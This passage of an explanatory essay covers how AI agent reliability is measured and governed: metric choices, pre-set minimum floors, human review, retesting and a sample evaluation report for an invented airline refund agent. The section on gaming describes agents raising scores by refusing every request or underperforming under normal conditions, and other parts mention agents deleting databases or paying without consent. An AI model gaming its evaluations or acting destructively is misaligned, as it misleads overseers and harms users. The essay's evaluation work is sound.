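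The Brier score has the opposite effect, because it rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.32 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.79 at 74.6%. That increase alone would raise overall reliability by 0.15, most of the 0.18 that separates the top and bottom agents. So the overall score may overstate how much reliability has improved.

The separate measures are better evidence for the claim. Calibration has improved, but consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures have improved little. Rabanser and colleagues also chose their measures before running the experiments, so they could not have chosen them for showing slow progress.

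The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The PREreview reviewer noted that developers mostly improve reliability through the scaffold, by adding retries, fallbacks and human checks. A finished product may therefore have improved more than the model inside it, but the study can't show whether it has.

Rabanser and colleagues reject a straight-line forecast that agents will reach 100% reliability in about three years, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That is plausible for failure rates, but their overall score isn't a failure rate, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean one failure in 100. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to the US standards agency NIST, makes readers more likely to mistake the score for a failure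 rate. It applies the range of 99.9% to 99.999% to reliability, whereas the essay applies it to accuracy.

### Is reliability just capability?

A sceptic could argue that there is no need to measure reliability separately, because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence is always 100%.

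Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as agents approach perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to remain because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. In the meantime, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and an accurate agent may do much worse when a customer rephrases a request.

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in outcome consistency, but only slightly when that accuracy is very high. At 80% accuracy, an agent's true outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36, if every task has the same chance of success, to 1, if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. At 95% the range is 0.81 to 1, and at 99% it is 0.96 to 1. The sceptic is therefore largely right about consistency once accuracy is very high.

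The argument is much weaker for the severity of failures. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time could still delete a database in the remaining 0.1%. On the tracker, three agents have accuracies of 79% to 80% and overall reliability scores of 0.84 to 0.86, but their harm scores are 0.47, 0.50 and 0.88. These harm scores are based on few violations, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a buyer who saw only accuracy and the overall score would have no reason to look for it.

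### Setting minimum scores before the test

A company can set a separate minimum for each quality, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes this for banks and insurers. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Under the proposal, an agent's profile states how independently it works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The tester sets the minimums, or *floors*, before the runs. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance.

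One of their examples is an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering and recommends what to do. It must never try to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, and it must never invent a fact in a draft. It must also meet a set threshold for recognising cases outside its area. An excellent success rate can't compensate for failing any of these requirements.

The two approaches are compatible. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend setting minimums for consistency and safety before an agent goes into use, and advise companies to look at the individual measures. Their overall score can still help a buyer narrow a long list of agents.

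A floor of "no violations" is easier to pass in a shorter test. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of independent runs has an 82% chance of passing a test of 20 runs, but only a 5% chance of passing one of 300. The floor therefore has to specify the number of runs, a number that Hsu and colleagues leave open.

A minimum success rate should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. If the minimum is 90% and an agent passes 95 of 100 tasks, the Wilson interval starts at 89%, so the results do not yet show that the agent meets the minimum. If it passes 190 of 200, the interval starts at 91%, and the results do show that it meets the minimum.

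### When a person checks the work

An agent with a lower score can still be reliable enough if someone reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads every change, but it would be unacceptable for running a database unsupervised.

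How much lower the score can be depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If an agent fails 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of the failures, 1% of the work goes out wrong. If the reviewer gets used to clicking "approve" and catches only 30%, 7% of the work goes out wrong.

Hsu and colleagues would therefore judge human approval by what reviewers do. They suggest recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A company can also insert wrong but harmless proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve proposals by reflex, the company should classify the agent as more independent than its official rules state.

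The actions an agent can take matter too. According to Hsu and colleagues, an agent that works alone but can only read records is less risky, other things being equal, than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. They grade actions by how hard each is to reverse, from reading a file to moving money and creating other agents. An airline could apply this by letting its agent issue travel credits, which staff can cancel, but requiring approval for payments to a card.

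### Gaming the scores and testing again

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Several of the measures make this easy. An agent that refuses every request is perfectly consistent and breaks few rules. An agent can also raise its robustness score by doing worse under ordinary conditions, because the score is calculated by dividing by the success rate under those conditions.

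Reporting the success rate next to every other measure exposes most of these tricks, but it doesn't reveal whether a developer has trained the agent on the test tasks. For comparisons between companies, Hsu and colleagues propose having an independent assessor use hidden tasks that change regularly. A company testing its own agent can also hold back some tasks until the final test.

A good result applies only to the version tested, so Princeton University recommends retesting at regular intervals. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change significantly. They list other changes that would usually cancel a profile, such as a new area of work or permission to take more serious actions.

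Retesting everything after each small change would be expensive, and Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need only a partial test. A sensible minimum is to repeat the tasks where a severe failure is possible and a random sample of the others. A small retest can still miss a real decline. The count of runs without a severe violation has to restart from zero, because 3,000 clean runs by the old model don't establish a limit on the new model's rate of severe violations.

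### A one-page report

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports include a score for each dimension, the variation between runs of each task, the effects of changed conditions, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. It also recommends publishing transcripts and stating whether a person will review the agent's work. The report below follows that advice for an invented airline refund agent.

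| Item | Result or description |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may prepare refunds for staff to approve. It may not pay them alone. |
| Version | Refund Agent 2.1, with the exact model release, scaffold, instructions, tools and permissions listed in an attached file. |
| Use covered | Refund requests in English for tickets bought directly from the airline. Group bookings are excluded. |
| Tasks | 200 requests, each based on a different customer's record. Two people solved every task by hand. An agent that does nothing passes 24%. |
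| Success rule | A program confirms the correct refund and no other change. A judge checks for consent and accurate information. |
| Runs | Five per task, 1,000 in total. Four runs that stopped when a server crashed were repeated. |
| Success rate | 94% as graded (95% interval 91% to 97%). People also labelled one random run of each task and passed 93% (89% to 96%). |
| Repeated runs | 175 tasks passed every time, 19 had mixed results and 6 never passed. |
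| Failures | 41 runs left a valid refund unpaid, 16 gave wrong information, and 3 paid the right refund without clear consent. |
| Wrong or forbidden payments | None in 1,000 runs, checked by a program. The 95% limit is 0.3% if all runs are independent and 1.5% if runs of a task always agree. |
| Changed conditions | Success changed by −1.5 points with reworded requests (−3.1 to +0.1) and −0.4 with tool faults (−2.0 to +1.2). |
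| Stated confidence | Discrimination is 0.61, too low to decide which refunds staff can skip. |
| Grading errors | In the 200 labelled runs, the program and judge together passed 5 of 14 failures and failed 3 of 186 successes. |
| Minimums for reviewed use, set before testing | The interval for human-labelled success must start at 85% or above, and the cautious limit on wrong payments must be below 2%. Both met. |
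| Minimums for acting alone, set before testing | The same two figures must be at least 95% and below 0.1%. Neither met. |
| Expiry | After three months, or on any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or refund policy. |
| Attached files | Tasks, answer keys, transcripts with customers' names removed, human labels, judge version and prompt, grading code, and changes made after testing began. |

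With these files, a reader can recalculate the intervals, grade the transcripts with another judge and check whether the airline changed its minimums after seeing the results.

The agent made no wrong payments, but 200 tasks are far too few to show a rate below 0.1%. While staff review the refunds, the airline can collect more evidence by recording every payment the agent proposes and every correction staff make. About 3,000 independent requests without a wrong proposal would meet the payment minimum, provided the agent stays the same and staff check each proposal properly. The airline would still have to raise the success rate, mostly by finding out why the agent leaves valid refunds unpaid.
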